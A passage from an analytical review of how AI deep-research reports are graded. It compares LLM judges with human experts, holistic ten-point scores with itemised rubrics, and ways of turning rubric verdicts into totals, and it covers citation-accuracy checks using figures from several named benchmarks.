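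The judge may therefore have done slightly or considerably better than chance. Fan and colleagues take the result as evidence that the tuning worked, but they give no figure for the untuned prompt on the same test.

### Preference, specific qualities and expertise

Many studies ask experts only which report they prefer. Hwang and colleagues tested what such preferences can establish, using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions from real users. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, measures the share of necessary points that a report covers (answer recall), the share of paragraphs that address the question (answer relevance), and two aspects of citation support. The overall score is the average of the four. Although the judge doesn't give a ten-point score, the study's lessons about human graders also apply to holistic scores.

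Five experts ranked reports three at a time, awarding gold, silver and bronze medals by their own overall preference rather than set criteria. Ties were allowed. The 200 questions produced 600 pairs of reports, and two experts judged each pair.

The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of the pairs and with the judge's overall score on 51.6%. On the pairs where both experts agreed, the judge matched them 62.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time if wins, losses and ties were equally common.

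The treatment of ties strongly affects measured agreement. Hwang and colleagues count it as a disagreement if one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. They write that half credit for such cases would raise the experts' agreement from 55% to 82.9%. That can't be quite right, since half credit for all of the remaining 45% would bring the total to only 77.5%. But a more generous rule could clearly raise the figure substantially, so it's risky to compare agreement between studies that handle ties differently.

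Four of the experts then rated reports on questions within or near their fields. For each report, they flagged irrelevant passages, checked five to eight central claims against the cited evidence, and rated from 1 to 5 how fully it covered what they expected. They then ranked the reports by preference as before. The full task took about 90 minutes for three reports, twice as long as ranking alone.

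In the last setting, all five experts wrote questions about topics they knew in depth, often from their own research, and rated the answers in the same way. The table shows the judge's agreement with both kinds of human verdict.

| Judge's measure | Field experts: preference | Field experts: same quality | Own questions: preference | Own questions: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
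| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

The first row is the most relevant to comprehensiveness scores. The judge's coverage scores agreed with the field experts' preferences in only 25% of pairs, with a rank correlation of zero. When Hwang and colleagues compared the same scores with those experts' coverage ratings of the same reports, agreement rose to 58.3% and the correlation to 0.49. A team that had collected only preferences would have concluded that its coverage measure had no value.

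Experts' preferences are a poor test of whether a judge measures a specific quality, because they combine several qualities and experts weight them differently. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on citations. If a judge gives a thorough but badly sourced report 9 out of 10 for comprehensiveness and an expert prefers a shorter report, the score may still be right. A judge can also agree with the experts' preferences because it responds to good organisation, without measuring comprehensiveness.

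Agreement of about 60% on coverage is modest, so the matched ratings don't show that the judge is accurate. Some of the disagreement on citations arose because the experts chose their own claims to check. In a follow-up, 15 researchers assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. They agreed with it in 69% of cases on whether a claim was fully supported, and in 75% on whether a given citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge rated a claim fully supported and the researcher did not.

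The judge's agreement with human raters on the average of all four measures fell from 66.7% to 58.7% when the raters had deeper expertise, although one might expect expertise to make ratings less noisy and so increase agreement. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge grades more like a researcher with general knowledge of the field than like a specialist. If so, comparisons with non-specialists will overstate how well a judge serves specialists.

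This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With 60 pairs in one setting and 75 in the other, the fall is about one standard error. The questions and one of the systems also differed between the settings. And on relevance, the judge agreed with the specialists more often than with the field experts.

### Asking people to approve a judge's verdict

Asking people whether they accept a judge's verdict is much quicker than having them grade a report from scratch, but it risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or opinion one has already seen.

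Hwang and colleagues took 151 cases in which an expert and the judge had independently given opposite answers about whether a passage was relevant, and showed the expert the judge's answer, with its reasoning where available. The experts insisted on their own answer in only 15% to 17% of cases. In the rest, they either switched to the judge's answer or accepted the difference as subjective.

Some of those changes of mind were probably improvements, since the judge may have noticed something the expert missed. But the experts switched significantly more often on questions outside their specialism, where they were less able to tell a good argument from one that only sounds good. An approval rate doesn't distinguish cases where the judge corrected an expert from those where it misled one.

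Approval was even higher in Huang and colleagues' guardrail system, which sends a decision to a human reviewer for confirmation when the model's confidence is low. The system sent 45 to 94 decisions for review per benchmark run. Reviewers disagreed with the model once or twice per run, which implies an approval rate of at least 95%. Huang and colleagues infer that the model is usually right even when its confidence is low.

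However, the reviewers spent an average of 57 seconds on a full report, while Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three. Across the benchmark, the system also missed 41% to 61% of the problematic final reports, depending on the underlying model. Most of the missed reports may be ones that no reviewer saw, and the decisions concerned safety and sources more than writing quality. Still, in under a minute, a reviewer can do little more than check that a verdict on a report sounds sensible.

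Reader approval is an especially weak test of ten-point scores because several scores can seem reasonable for the same report. A reader who accepts an 8 for the bus report might have accepted a 7 or a 9 as readily. Researchers could test for this by showing some readers the judge's real score and others a score two points lower. If both groups approve equally often, their approval is not evidence that the judge's score is accurate.

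The problem gets worse near the top of the scale. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a research system that keeps a map of what it has learned and where the gaps are. On one benchmark, the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the system's reports 99.99 out of 100 for depth, and 99.95 when the system ran without the map. A reader might find both scores fair for very detailed reports, but that agreement would not show that the judge can tell the two versions apart.

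### Agreement on systems without agreement on reports

Hwang and colleagues' judge agreed with experts more closely when ranking systems than when ranking individual reports. Kendall's tau was 0.40 for the six systems' average scores and 0.25 for individual reports. Counting only the pairs on which both experts agreed raised these figures to 0.60 and 0.36.

One system, Elicit, caused much of the disagreement about the ranking. The experts placed it fifth and the judge placed it second. In the final rankings, the judge and the experts ordered four of the 15 pairs of systems differently, and three of those four involve Elicit. Without Elicit, tau rises to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where the experts agreed, but the figures for individual reports remain much lower.

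Hwang and colleagues converted all reports to a common format to hide which system wrote them, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports harder to read. That would explain why the experts ranked Elicit low, but leaving out a system after seeing the results makes the perfect score less impressive.

A judge can rank systems correctly without assessing what the reports say. Suppose experts prefer system A's report to system B's on 60% of questions. A judge that recognised A by its formatting and always gave it the higher score would rank the systems correctly and agree with the experts on 60% of pairs. A second judge that preferred A on a random 60% of questions would also rank the systems correctly, but it would agree with the experts on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of pairs. Neither judge's scores would identify A's bad reports.

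Either judge would be adequate for finding which of the systems already compared is better on average, but the one that relies on formatting could fail once a system with a different style is added. A correct ranking of four or five systems is therefore weaker evidence of a judge's reliability than it appears, and checking agreement on individual reports is useful even if only the system ranking matters.

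Agreement also depends on how different the systems are. Hwang and colleagues recalculated their results for several subsets, using the same judge and human rankings.

| Systems compared | Between experts | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |

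The same judge's published agreement could thus be 84% or 43%, depending on the choice of systems, which makes it hard to compare methods across studies. RACE's 71.3% on four systems and the 51.6% here may differ because of the method, the systems or the treatment of ties. The bottom rows are the most relevant to developers, who usually want to compare a system with a slightly changed version of itself or a close competitor.

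### Would newer judges agree more?

The judges in these comparisons range from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025. Hwang and colleagues rescored their reports with several models to see whether the choice of judge mattered. Agreement with the experts' preferences varied little, from 51.5% for GPT-5, which scored half of the questions, to 57.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Turning on Sonnet's reasoning mode lowered its agreement to 53.3%.

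The models' overall scores correlated strongly with one another, at 0.73 to 0.92, so the disagreement with the experts was not limited to one model. The models all used the same rubrics, which probably accounts for some of the similarity. The test therefore doesn't show how much their scores would differ with a ten-point prompt, which doesn't specify what a comprehensive report should contain.

Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so a current judge would probably catch more omissions and follow a detailed prompt more closely. The GPT-5 result on investment reports suggests that the choice of model can matter a lot in some settings. But part of the disagreement exists because experts want different things from a report, and a stronger model can't resolve that unless the prompt specifies whose needs the report should meet.

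## Comparisons of ten-point scores with itemised rubrics

A ten-point prompt asks for a score without specifying what a comprehensive report on, for example, electric buses should contain. A rubric lists these requirements before the judge receives any report, so a reader who doubts the score can check which requirements the report missed. But the rubric can omit something important, and someone has to decide how to combine dozens of verdicts into one score.

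### From verdicts to a total

In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues add up the weighted verdicts and divide by the sum of the positive weights. Items with a weight of 4 or 5 are mandatory, meaning a report without one is fundamentally flawed. Smaller positive weights mark optional strengths. The table applies this method to the invented bus report from the first section and to a second invented report on the same question.

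| Rubric item | Weight | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the purchase price of both kinds of bus | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Covers chargers and the grid connection | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Discusses loss of range in cold weather | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| States a total cost and its assumptions | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Compares a city that has already converted | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Presents a manufacturer's range figure as the range in service | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |
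| Sum of points | | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Both reports score 10.5/20, or 0.53, although the second omits the cost of a bus. A city treasurer would notice this omission in the rubric's rows but not in the total. The total alone is hardly more informative than an 8 out of 10 for comprehensiveness.

Sharma and colleagues also grade without half marks, counting "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied". The first report's score then falls to 0.40 and the second's to 0.45, which breaks the tie. The second report leads partly because a fault that is only half present no longer lowers its score.

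Weights can also make one fault decisive. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on real requests to its research system. A positive rubric item is worth up to 20 points, but a dangerous medical recommendation can lose a report 500. The medical rubrics have about 29 positive items each, so one such penalty would cancel most or all of a report's points. A judge giving a single score might also mark a report down heavily for dangerous advice, but a plain prompt doesn't require it to.

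### How well judges mark single items

Sharma and colleagues tested three judges, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against nine experts who marked the same items for 303 reports, three for each of 101 tasks. With yes-or-no verdicts, the macro-F1 between judge and experts was 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the judge and on which system wrote the reports. It fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 with three-level verdicts.

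Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more discriminating. But some of the difference in agreement comes from the statistic. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would give a macro-F1 of 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. On that assumption, the average yes-or-no result is 46% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, and the average three-level result 32%. Two levels still do better, but by less than in the raw scores. The three research systems rank in the same order under both methods.

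A macro-F1 of around 0.73 means roughly one verdict in four may be wrong, if errors are split evenly between the two verdicts. A developer who uses the list of failed items to fix a system should therefore check the report before acting on any one item. The judges and experts disagreed less often on mandatory items, and slightly more often on items about references and combining information from several sources.

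The wording of the items affects these results, and longer items aren't necessarily clearer. When Sharma and colleagues included short examples of what would satisfy an item, macro-F1 for yes-or-no verdicts rose by one to three points. When they had a language model expand each item into a sentence of about 100 words with further facts and definitions, macro-F1 fell by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. If the human verdicts still referred to the original items, as seems likely, some of the fall arose because the judge was answering a more demanding question than the experts had.

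Good rubric items take a lot of work to write. For each task, one expert wrote the question and rubric, a second reviewed them and negotiated changes, and a third made a final check. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human labour, or about 28 hours per task. The experts had strong technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in the question's topic.

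### When a plain score was the first attempt

In *LiveResearchBench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks from daily life, business and academia, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) tried plain scoring before turning to more detailed methods. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a single rating in a fixed range, such as 0 to 10, and described what each score meant. Agreement with human graders was below 60% for every quality they tested.

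The judges' explanations were often vague praise, such as that a report was well written overall. Wang and colleagues observed that once a judge had assessed a report favourably, it rarely examined the details, so it missed errors and gave inflated scores. The researchers then chose a different format for each quality.

| Quality | What the judge does | Reported agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
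| Presentation | Answers ten yes-or-no questions, the same for every report | 98.3% |
| Coverage | Answers yes-or-no questions written for the task | 100% |
| Consistency | Lists contradictions within the report | 82% |
| Citation association | Lists claims that lack a proper citation | 85.9% |
| Depth | Compares the report with a baseline report | 92.5% |

These figures are much higher than 60%, but they measure different things. For presentation, a human expert answered 300 of the checklist questions, then read the judges' answers and reasons and said which judge's assessment was best. The 98.3% is the share of cases in which the expert favoured Gemini, GPT-5 or both. Two judges answering yes-or-no questions at random would reach 75% on this measure, because one of them must be right whenever they disagree.

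Gemini alone reached 95% and GPT-5 alone reached 85%. The benchmark averages the two judges' scores, so 90% is a fairer estimate of how often a verdict on presentation is acceptable. The 100% for coverage has the same weakness, since it comes from the same procedure, and it rests on only 72 questions. In both tests, the experts also read the judges' reasons before stating a preference, which makes the anchoring described in the previous section more likely.

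For consistency and citation association, people checked 128 problems that the judges flagged and confirmed 82% and 85.9% of them, respectively. This shows that most of the flagged problems were real, but the check did not measure how many problems the judges missed. The 92.5% for depth comes from 40 comparisons on which the judges disagreed, and the expert had again seen the judges' reasoning first.

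The study is reasonable evidence that specific questions work better than a plain score, but it doesn't show an improvement of 25 or 40 percentage points. Wang and colleagues mention the unsuccessful trial of plain scores only briefly, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A stronger argument for the separate formats is that they seem to measure different qualities. Across the 17 systems in Wang and colleagues' main results, presentation and coverage have a correlation of −0.53. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, scores 81.9 for presentation and 49.2 for coverage. By contrast, comprehensiveness and coherence have a correlation of 0.97 in WebThinker's table, where one prompt produced all the scores. The two studies tested different systems on different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Wang and colleagues' two scores together give a developer more information than either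 would alone.

The consistency format also produces a score with ten steps. A report scores 100 if it has no contradictions, 90 if it has one or two, and 10 if it has 18 or more. This scale is about as coarse as WebThinker's, but the number of listed contradictions determines the score, and a reader can check the list.

### Four ways of grading the same 45 reports

Han and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used three reports for each of 15 questions. Two experts in the relevant field gave each report an overall score from 1 to 5, which took them about an hour and a half per report. Five judge models then graded the same reports in four ways, starting with a single overall score and adding detail at each step.

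The second method asks for scores on five broad qualities. The third breaks these into 101 items that apply to any report, such as whether it states its scope and limitations. The fourth adds guidance an expert wrote for the particular question. For a report on value iteration, an algorithm for finding the best sequence of decisions, this guidance lists twelve points, including that the report should prove a certain mathematical property and construct a case in which value iteration fails.

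| Grading method | Spearman's rho with experts | Pairwise agreement with experts | ICC between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.59 | 68% | 0.48 |
| Five qualities | 0.62 | 77% | 0.37 |
| 101 general items | 0.59 | 76% | 0.38 |
| 101 general items and expert guidance | 0.71 | 84% | 0.56 |
| One expert with the other | 0.74 | 79% | |

The 101 general items had no better rank correlation with the experts than the single score, and the five judges agreed less with one another when using them. Correlation and agreement improved only when the judges received the guidance for the question. Knowing what a good answer must contain seems to matter more than the number of items. Without guidance on what the subject requires, a judge deciding whether a report "fully covers" it faces much the same problem as one scoring comprehensiveness out of ten.

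The general items do have some use, however. When Han and colleagues removed either the items or the guidance from the complete method, agreement with the experts fell on all their measures.

Pairwise agreement with experts rose from 68% with a single overall score to 77% with an average of several scores, but ties may explain the increase. Han and colleagues count a pair as a match only if the judge and the experts prefer the same report or both rate the two reports as tied. A single score produces more ties than an average, so it probably missed some matches for that reason.

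Three reports per question give only 45 pairs, so the rise from 68% to 84% amounts to about seven pairs. Differences of 0.03 in rho mean very little in a sample this small. The judges' 84% can exceed the experts' 79% because Han and colleagues compared the judges with the two experts' average.

DEER also shows that rubrics and ten-point scores can be combined, since its judge scores each of the 101 items from 1 to 10. Han and colleagues compared this scale, which describes five bands of scores, with two alternatives on the same reports. Its scores agreed with the experts' better than those from a five-point scale with descriptions or a ten-point scale without them. Earlier tests on short texts slightly favoured 0–5 scales, but this result suggests that ten points are not too many if the judge is told what to look for and what the scores mean.

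DEER's main results include WebThinker, so we can compare its scores under the two approaches. WebThinker averaged about 8.4 for comprehensiveness in its developers' evaluation and finished slightly ahead of Gemini's research system. In DEER, it scored 4.4 for fulfilling the request and 5.9 for structure, while a newer Gemini system scored 4.7 and 6.5.

DEER's questions are much harder because they are adapted from an exam that experts wrote to challenge language models. The two evaluations also tested different versions of both systems, so the results don't show that the first ranking was wrong. But they do show that an 8 on one set of questions is a poor guide to performance on another, even when both scales end at ten.

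### Accurate verdicts and a poor total

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (October 2026) studied how to combine the verdicts. Each task in their benchmark starts from a Wikipedia article, such as the one on the Cray-1 supercomputer, and follows links up to three steps away. A language model writes a research question about the material and one rubric item for each link, to check whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. The 144 tasks have 44,102 items, about 306 each.

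Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three judges, agreed with human-reviewed verdicts at a macro-F1 of 0.893 for yes-or-no marks and 0.806 for three-level marks. It reached no more than 0.76 on ResearchRubrics. Deciding whether a report mentions a connection between two subjects is probably easier than deciding whether it has met an unstated expectation of a good analysis.

In a second test, three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. Huang and colleagues compared the average overall rating with three ways of turning the judge's verdicts into a total.

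| How the verdicts become a total | Spearman's rho with experts' overall rating |
|---|---|
| Share of all items covered | 0.597 |
| Average of the shares at one, two and three links | 0.718 |
| Structured score for breadth and depth | 0.833 |

All three totals use the same verdicts on the same reports and differ only in how they are calculated. Simple counting does badly because 80% of the items are three links away from the main subject. A report can include many of these details from one area and still leave out most of what the question is about.

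The structured score treats the items as a tree, with the main directions at the top and details below them. For breadth, each item that has others below it gets the value:

B = 0.6·x + 0.4·(average B of the items directly below it)

Here x is 1 if the report covers the item and 0 if it doesn't. An item with nothing below it gets x, and the report's breadth is the average over the main directions. Depth is calculated similarly, but it gives the best-covered branches more weight and reduces the credit for details when the report skips the step that leads to them. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth, so a report can't make up for very poor breadth with depth.

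Suppose a small rubric for the bus question has two main directions, costs and daily operation, with eight details under costs and two under daily operation. One report covers costs and all eight of its details but omits daily operation. A second report covers both directions, with three of the cost details and one of the operating details.

| Illustrative scores | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
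| Share of all 12 items covered | 75% | 50% |
| Breadth | 50% | 78% |
| Depth | 67% | 86% |
| Overall structured score | 58% | 81% |

The first report is well ahead of the second by simple counting but behind it on the structured score. Most readers who asked for an overview of the change to electric buses would probably prefer the second report. A judge can therefore mark every item correctly, and so have a high macro-F1, but still produce a misleading total.

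The 0.833 may be somewhat too high because the experts rated breadth and depth, the qualities the formula was designed to capture. If Huang and colleagues also refined the formula after seeing how it fitted these 72 reports, it would do slightly worse on new ones. However, they found that moderate changes to the weights barely altered the ranking of systems.

The comparison doesn't include a language model giving a single ten-point score, so it doesn't show how much better the structured score is. It also uses experts' scores out of ten as the standard. Huang and colleagues evidently consider a ten-point score a reasonable summary of quality when three experts have read the report. The scale itself is therefore not the reason to doubt a single score from a language model.

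### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric gives no credit for a good idea that its writer didn't think of. A rubric based on one of the two reports on Japan's elderly consumers, from the first section, would mark the other incomplete. A holistic judge could rate both as useful, although it might not weigh them sensibly.

Drawing on more than one expert can reduce this problem. *RubricAtlas* collects requirements that recur across expert reports of the same type, and its experiments on choosing reference reports support combining several rather than relying on one. Its total score still reflects only whether an analysis is present. The rules it tested for judging whether an argument is valid are excluded from the score because they need more validation.

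DeepResearch Bench II, a successor to the benchmark that introduced RACE, also takes its rubrics from expert reports. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, it has 132 tasks, split evenly between two languages, and 9,430 rubric items on recall of information, analysis and presentation. A model extracted and checked the items, people revised them, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them, or about two and a half minutes per item. ResearchRubrics, by comparison, took over an hour of human work per item, including writing the questions.

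Scores from different rubrics are not comparable. OpenAI's research system met about two-thirds of the weighted requirements in ResearchRubrics but scored only 40% for information recall on DeepResearch Bench II, in the results that Huang and colleagues list. A team therefore can't judge whether a report is good enough from a score such as 70% alone. It also needs to know which requirements the report failed, or how well an expert's report would score on the same rubric.

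Very long rubrics may also include things that readers don't need. The best system on DRBench Pro, Claude Opus 5, reached 57% overall coverage. The research questions deliberately don't reveal the rubric items, so a system has to guess which of several hundred connections the rubric contains. A report could answer the question clearly and sufficiently and still miss many of them.

A rubric item that states the correct answer may need updating, but one that names only the subject may let a wrong answer pass. For one item in Wang and colleagues' checklists, the judge checks whether the report gives the size of the American market for business AI services in 2024 and 2025. The item doesn't state the figure, so nobody has to update it when a better estimate appears. But a report with the wrong figure could pass, because the judge's instructions require correct information while the checklist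 provides no figure for comparison.

In *DRACO*, about half the rubric items test facts that the report must state correctly. These items give the judge knowledge that WebThinker's judges lacked when they scored factuality, but someone has to replace the items when the facts change. They also catch only the errors that an expert anticipated, so a false statement elsewhere in the report may not affect any item's score. A rubric full of facts therefore doesn't replace a check of the report's own claims.

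Itemised rubrics take expert time to write. For DRACO, an expert needed 45 to 60 minutes to draft a rubric with a language model's help, and other experts then reviewed it. About 45% of the tasks went back for revision because Perplexity's own system had scored above 90% on them. Applying a rubric takes less effort than writing one, but more computation than producing a plain score. ResearchRubrics has about 26 items per task and gives the judge one item per prompt, so grading a report takes about 26 calls instead of one. Han and colleagues put the cost of DEER at 50 cents to a dollar per report, including its separate check of claims against sources.

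Itemised rubrics are practical for a benchmark that many teams will use, but less so for a person evaluating one report on a new question, because nobody has written a rubric for that question.

Longer reports have more room to satisfy rubric items. In ResearchRubrics, the correlation between length and score is about 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini's and OpenAI's reports, so length would account for only about 6% to 8% of the variation in scores within one system. Some of this is deserved, because longer reports may contain more of what the experts asked for. Sharma and colleagues note that only an experiment that changes the length but not the information could separate the effect of length from that of content.

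Huang and colleagues asked seven models to aim for 1,200 words on 24 of their questions. Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports by almost half, and its coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. Gemma 4, whose reports had been much shorter, wrote more, and its coverage rose from 32.1% to 34.0%. The same three models stayed at the top, though in a different order, so length explains some of the differences but not most of them.

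The effect also depends on what the items measure. Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between length and DEER's quality score across 800 reports. Many of DEER's items assess how well a report does something, which extra pages don't necessarily improve. A method that counts errors may even penalise length. Wang and colleagues deduct points for each contradiction without adjusting for length, and they suggest that some systems did well on consistency partly because their reports were short.

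A language model that writes a benchmark's questions and rubric items may favour answers like its own. Claude Opus 4.8 built DRBench Pro, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first on it. To check for this bias, Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, from a different developer, rebuild ten of the tasks from the same Wikipedia articles.

| Average coverage on ten tasks | Built by Claude Opus 4.8 | Built by Kimi K2.6 |
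|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1% | 25.8% |

Claude still came first, but its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 10.2 to 6.0. Its lead over Sonar Reasoning Pro grew slightly in points but shrank after Huang and colleagues adjusted for the spread of scores on each task. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the test makes it plausible that the choice of model gave Claude some advantage. A small lead on a model-written rubric therefore deserves little confidence without such a check.

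LiveResearchBench may have a similar problem. GPT-5 is one of its two judges and also drafted the coverage checklists, which people then checked. The three systems with the highest averages in Wang and colleagues' results all run on GPT-5. That may be because GPT-5 was the best model at the time, but these results can't rule out favouritism.

Judge models also differ in strictness when they grade yes-or-no items. DRACO had three models grade the same reports with the same rubrics. Perplexity's best system scored 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The gap of 25 percentage points between the highest and lowest scores equals 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, slightly more than the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges of the Brazilian essays in the third section.

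All three judges ranked the top systems in mostly the same order, with Perplexity's two systems always first. But Gemini scored OpenAI's o3 system 5.4 points above Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored Opus 9.3 points above o3. Repeated grading by one judge would not have revealed this disagreement, since Gemini's scores varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs. Anyone using a rubric score to certify a report therefore has to specify the judge as well as the pass mark.

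Perplexity built DRACO and its own system ranked first on it, which is a reason to be suspicious of the result. But the tasks come from requests that had left Perplexity's users dissatisfied, and the developers revised the tasks on which its system did too well. Both choices should have worked against the company.

### Scores and rubrics as training rewards

Developers can also use a judge's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that a research system learns to write more like its higher-scoring reports on each question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed using rubric-based scores as the rewards in subjects where a program can't verify the answer.

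A single ten-point score makes a weak reward if the judge gives most reports an 8. Suppose 80% of a system's attempts get an 8, and each training step compares eight attempts at the same question. In about 17% of steps, all eight would get an 8 and the system would learn nothing. In the remaining steps, random variation in the judge could account for much of the differences between scores. An average over many rubric items rarely produces such ties, and it can rise when a revision fixes a specific omission.

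Training requires rubrics for far more questions than benchmarking does. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a collection of about 21,400 research questions with an average of 7.5 rubric items each, some drawn from published survey articles. At ResearchRubrics' rate of 28 hours per task, people would need about 600,000 hours to write rubrics for that many questions. Developers therefore have to generate most training rubrics automatically, which raises the earlier concern that rubrics may reflect the model that wrote them.

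*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* trains a separate model to write the rubrics. It compares four sources of rewards for the same research system, Tongyi DeepResearch: general human-defined rubrics, rubrics from GPT-5, rubrics from a model trained to imitate examples, and rubrics from a model also trained with reinforcement learning. The system's reports were best on every quality measured when the rewards came from the last source.

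This experiment compares rubrics only with other rubrics, so it doesn't show how well a system would do if it learned from a single ten-point score for each report. The improvement was measured on DeepResearch Bench, where another language model writes the criteria and gives the marks. A system trained to score well with one judge may score well with another for the same reasons, including a shared bias towards certain kinds of report. Human readers could test whether the reports became more useful if they didn't know which version they were reading and had time to open the sources.

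## Checks of claims and citations against their sources

A reader who opens the sources can catch errors that no rubric writer anticipated, but few people have time to do this for a report with a hundred citations. Several benchmarks therefore use a language model to check the citations. This task is much narrower than grading a report, because the model only has to decide whether one page supports one claim.

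### From three sentences to a percentage

Suppose the bus report contains three claims. It states that a depot charger costs about €50,000 and links to a price list. It states that a battery bus costs 40% more than a diesel bus and links to a study. It states that drivers need two days of retraining but gives no link.

FACT, the check that Du and colleagues built for DeepResearch Bench, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the first two claims and judge them against the pages they cite.

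| Claim | Content of the cited page | FACT's verdict | More detailed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charger costs about €50,000 | Prices from €48,000 to €53,000 | supported | supported |
| A battery bus costs 40% more than a diesel bus | A battery bus costs twice as much | not supported | contradicted |
| Drivers need two days of retraining | (no citation) | skipped | no evidence |

FACT's citation accuracy for these claims is one out of two, or 50%. FACT gives the same verdict whether a cited page contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it. A city treasurer would want to know which happened, because a contradiction suggests that the price is wrong, while an omission may only mean that the link is wrong.

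Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, a study of how research systems revise their reports, use separate verdicts for contradicted claims and claims with insufficient evidence. They also calculate two rates:

citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation

claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Of the three claims, the sources support 50% of those with citations and 33% of the total. The whole bus report has 34 supported claims, six cited claims that failed the check and twelve uncited claims, so the same measures are 85% and 65%.

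The two rates can be much further apart. When OpenAI's research system answered the ResearchRubrics questions, the cited pages supported 63.6% of the claims with citations but only 28.8% of all claims, so fewer than half of the claims had a citation. Some of the uncited claims may not have needed one, so low groundedness doesn't prove that the research was bad.

FACT calculates the accuracy for each task and then averages the results. If one report has two supported statements out of two and another has 100 out of 200, the average is 75%, although the cited pages support only about half of all the statements. A system can therefore improve its average by citing very little on difficult questions, as long as it cites something.

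### High quality scores and poor citations

Du and colleagues scored the same 16 systems with both FACT and RACE, the quality score that compares a report with a reference. The table shows seven of them. The last three listed are ordinary language models with a search tool.

| System | Quality score | Citation accuracy | Supported statements per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
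| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.5 | 94.0% | 9.8 |

Among the four deep research systems, the two with the best quality scores have the lowest citation accuracy. Across all 16 systems, the rank correlation between quality and citation accuracy is −0.29. With so few systems, this correlation could have arisen by chance, but it does not support the idea that a well-scored system cites accurately.

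A quality score can miss large differences in citation accuracy. Grok and Sonar Reasoning Pro have almost the same quality score and almost the same number of supported statements, but the cited pages support 84% of Grok's cited statements and only 39% of Sonar's.

The quality score does rise with the number of supported statements (rank correlation 0.64), which makes sense because a report with more well-researched content is likely to seem more comprehensive. But such a report can also contain more errors. Gemini's figures imply roughly 25 unsupported statements per report, compared with fewer than two for Grok, even though their accuracy rates differ by only two percentage points.

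RACE removes citations before scoring, so it can't detect bad ones. The reports also date from April and May 2025, and newer systems may cite better. The comparison is still a reason not to treat a high score as a sign of careful sourcing.

Han and colleagues make a cleaner comparison in DEER by testing the same model with and without web search. GPT-5 averaged 6.98 out of ten over the five report-quality dimensions in both cases. Its score for information integrity, which covers support for claims and the quality of references, was 2.11 without search and 5.63 with it. Claude Opus 4.5's quality average fell slightly with search, from 6.59 to 6.08, while its integrity score rose from 2.27 to 7.03.

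A model without search has few usable sources to cite, so a low integrity score doesn't mean its claims are false. But someone who saw only the quality scores couldn't have told which of GPT-5's reports came from actual research.

### Claims without their own citation

Writers often cite a source once and then draw several conclusions from it. If the bus report continues with "chargers for 100 buses would therefore cost about €5 million", FACT would skip that sentence, even though it depends on the price list cited earlier.

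DEER's check covers such sentences by sorting claims into six classes. A claim may have its own citation, depend on one in the same section, or depend on one in an earlier section. It may also summarize the report, need no source, or need a source but have none. When a claim depends on a citation in another sentence, the model identifies that earlier sentence and checks the claim against the source cited there.

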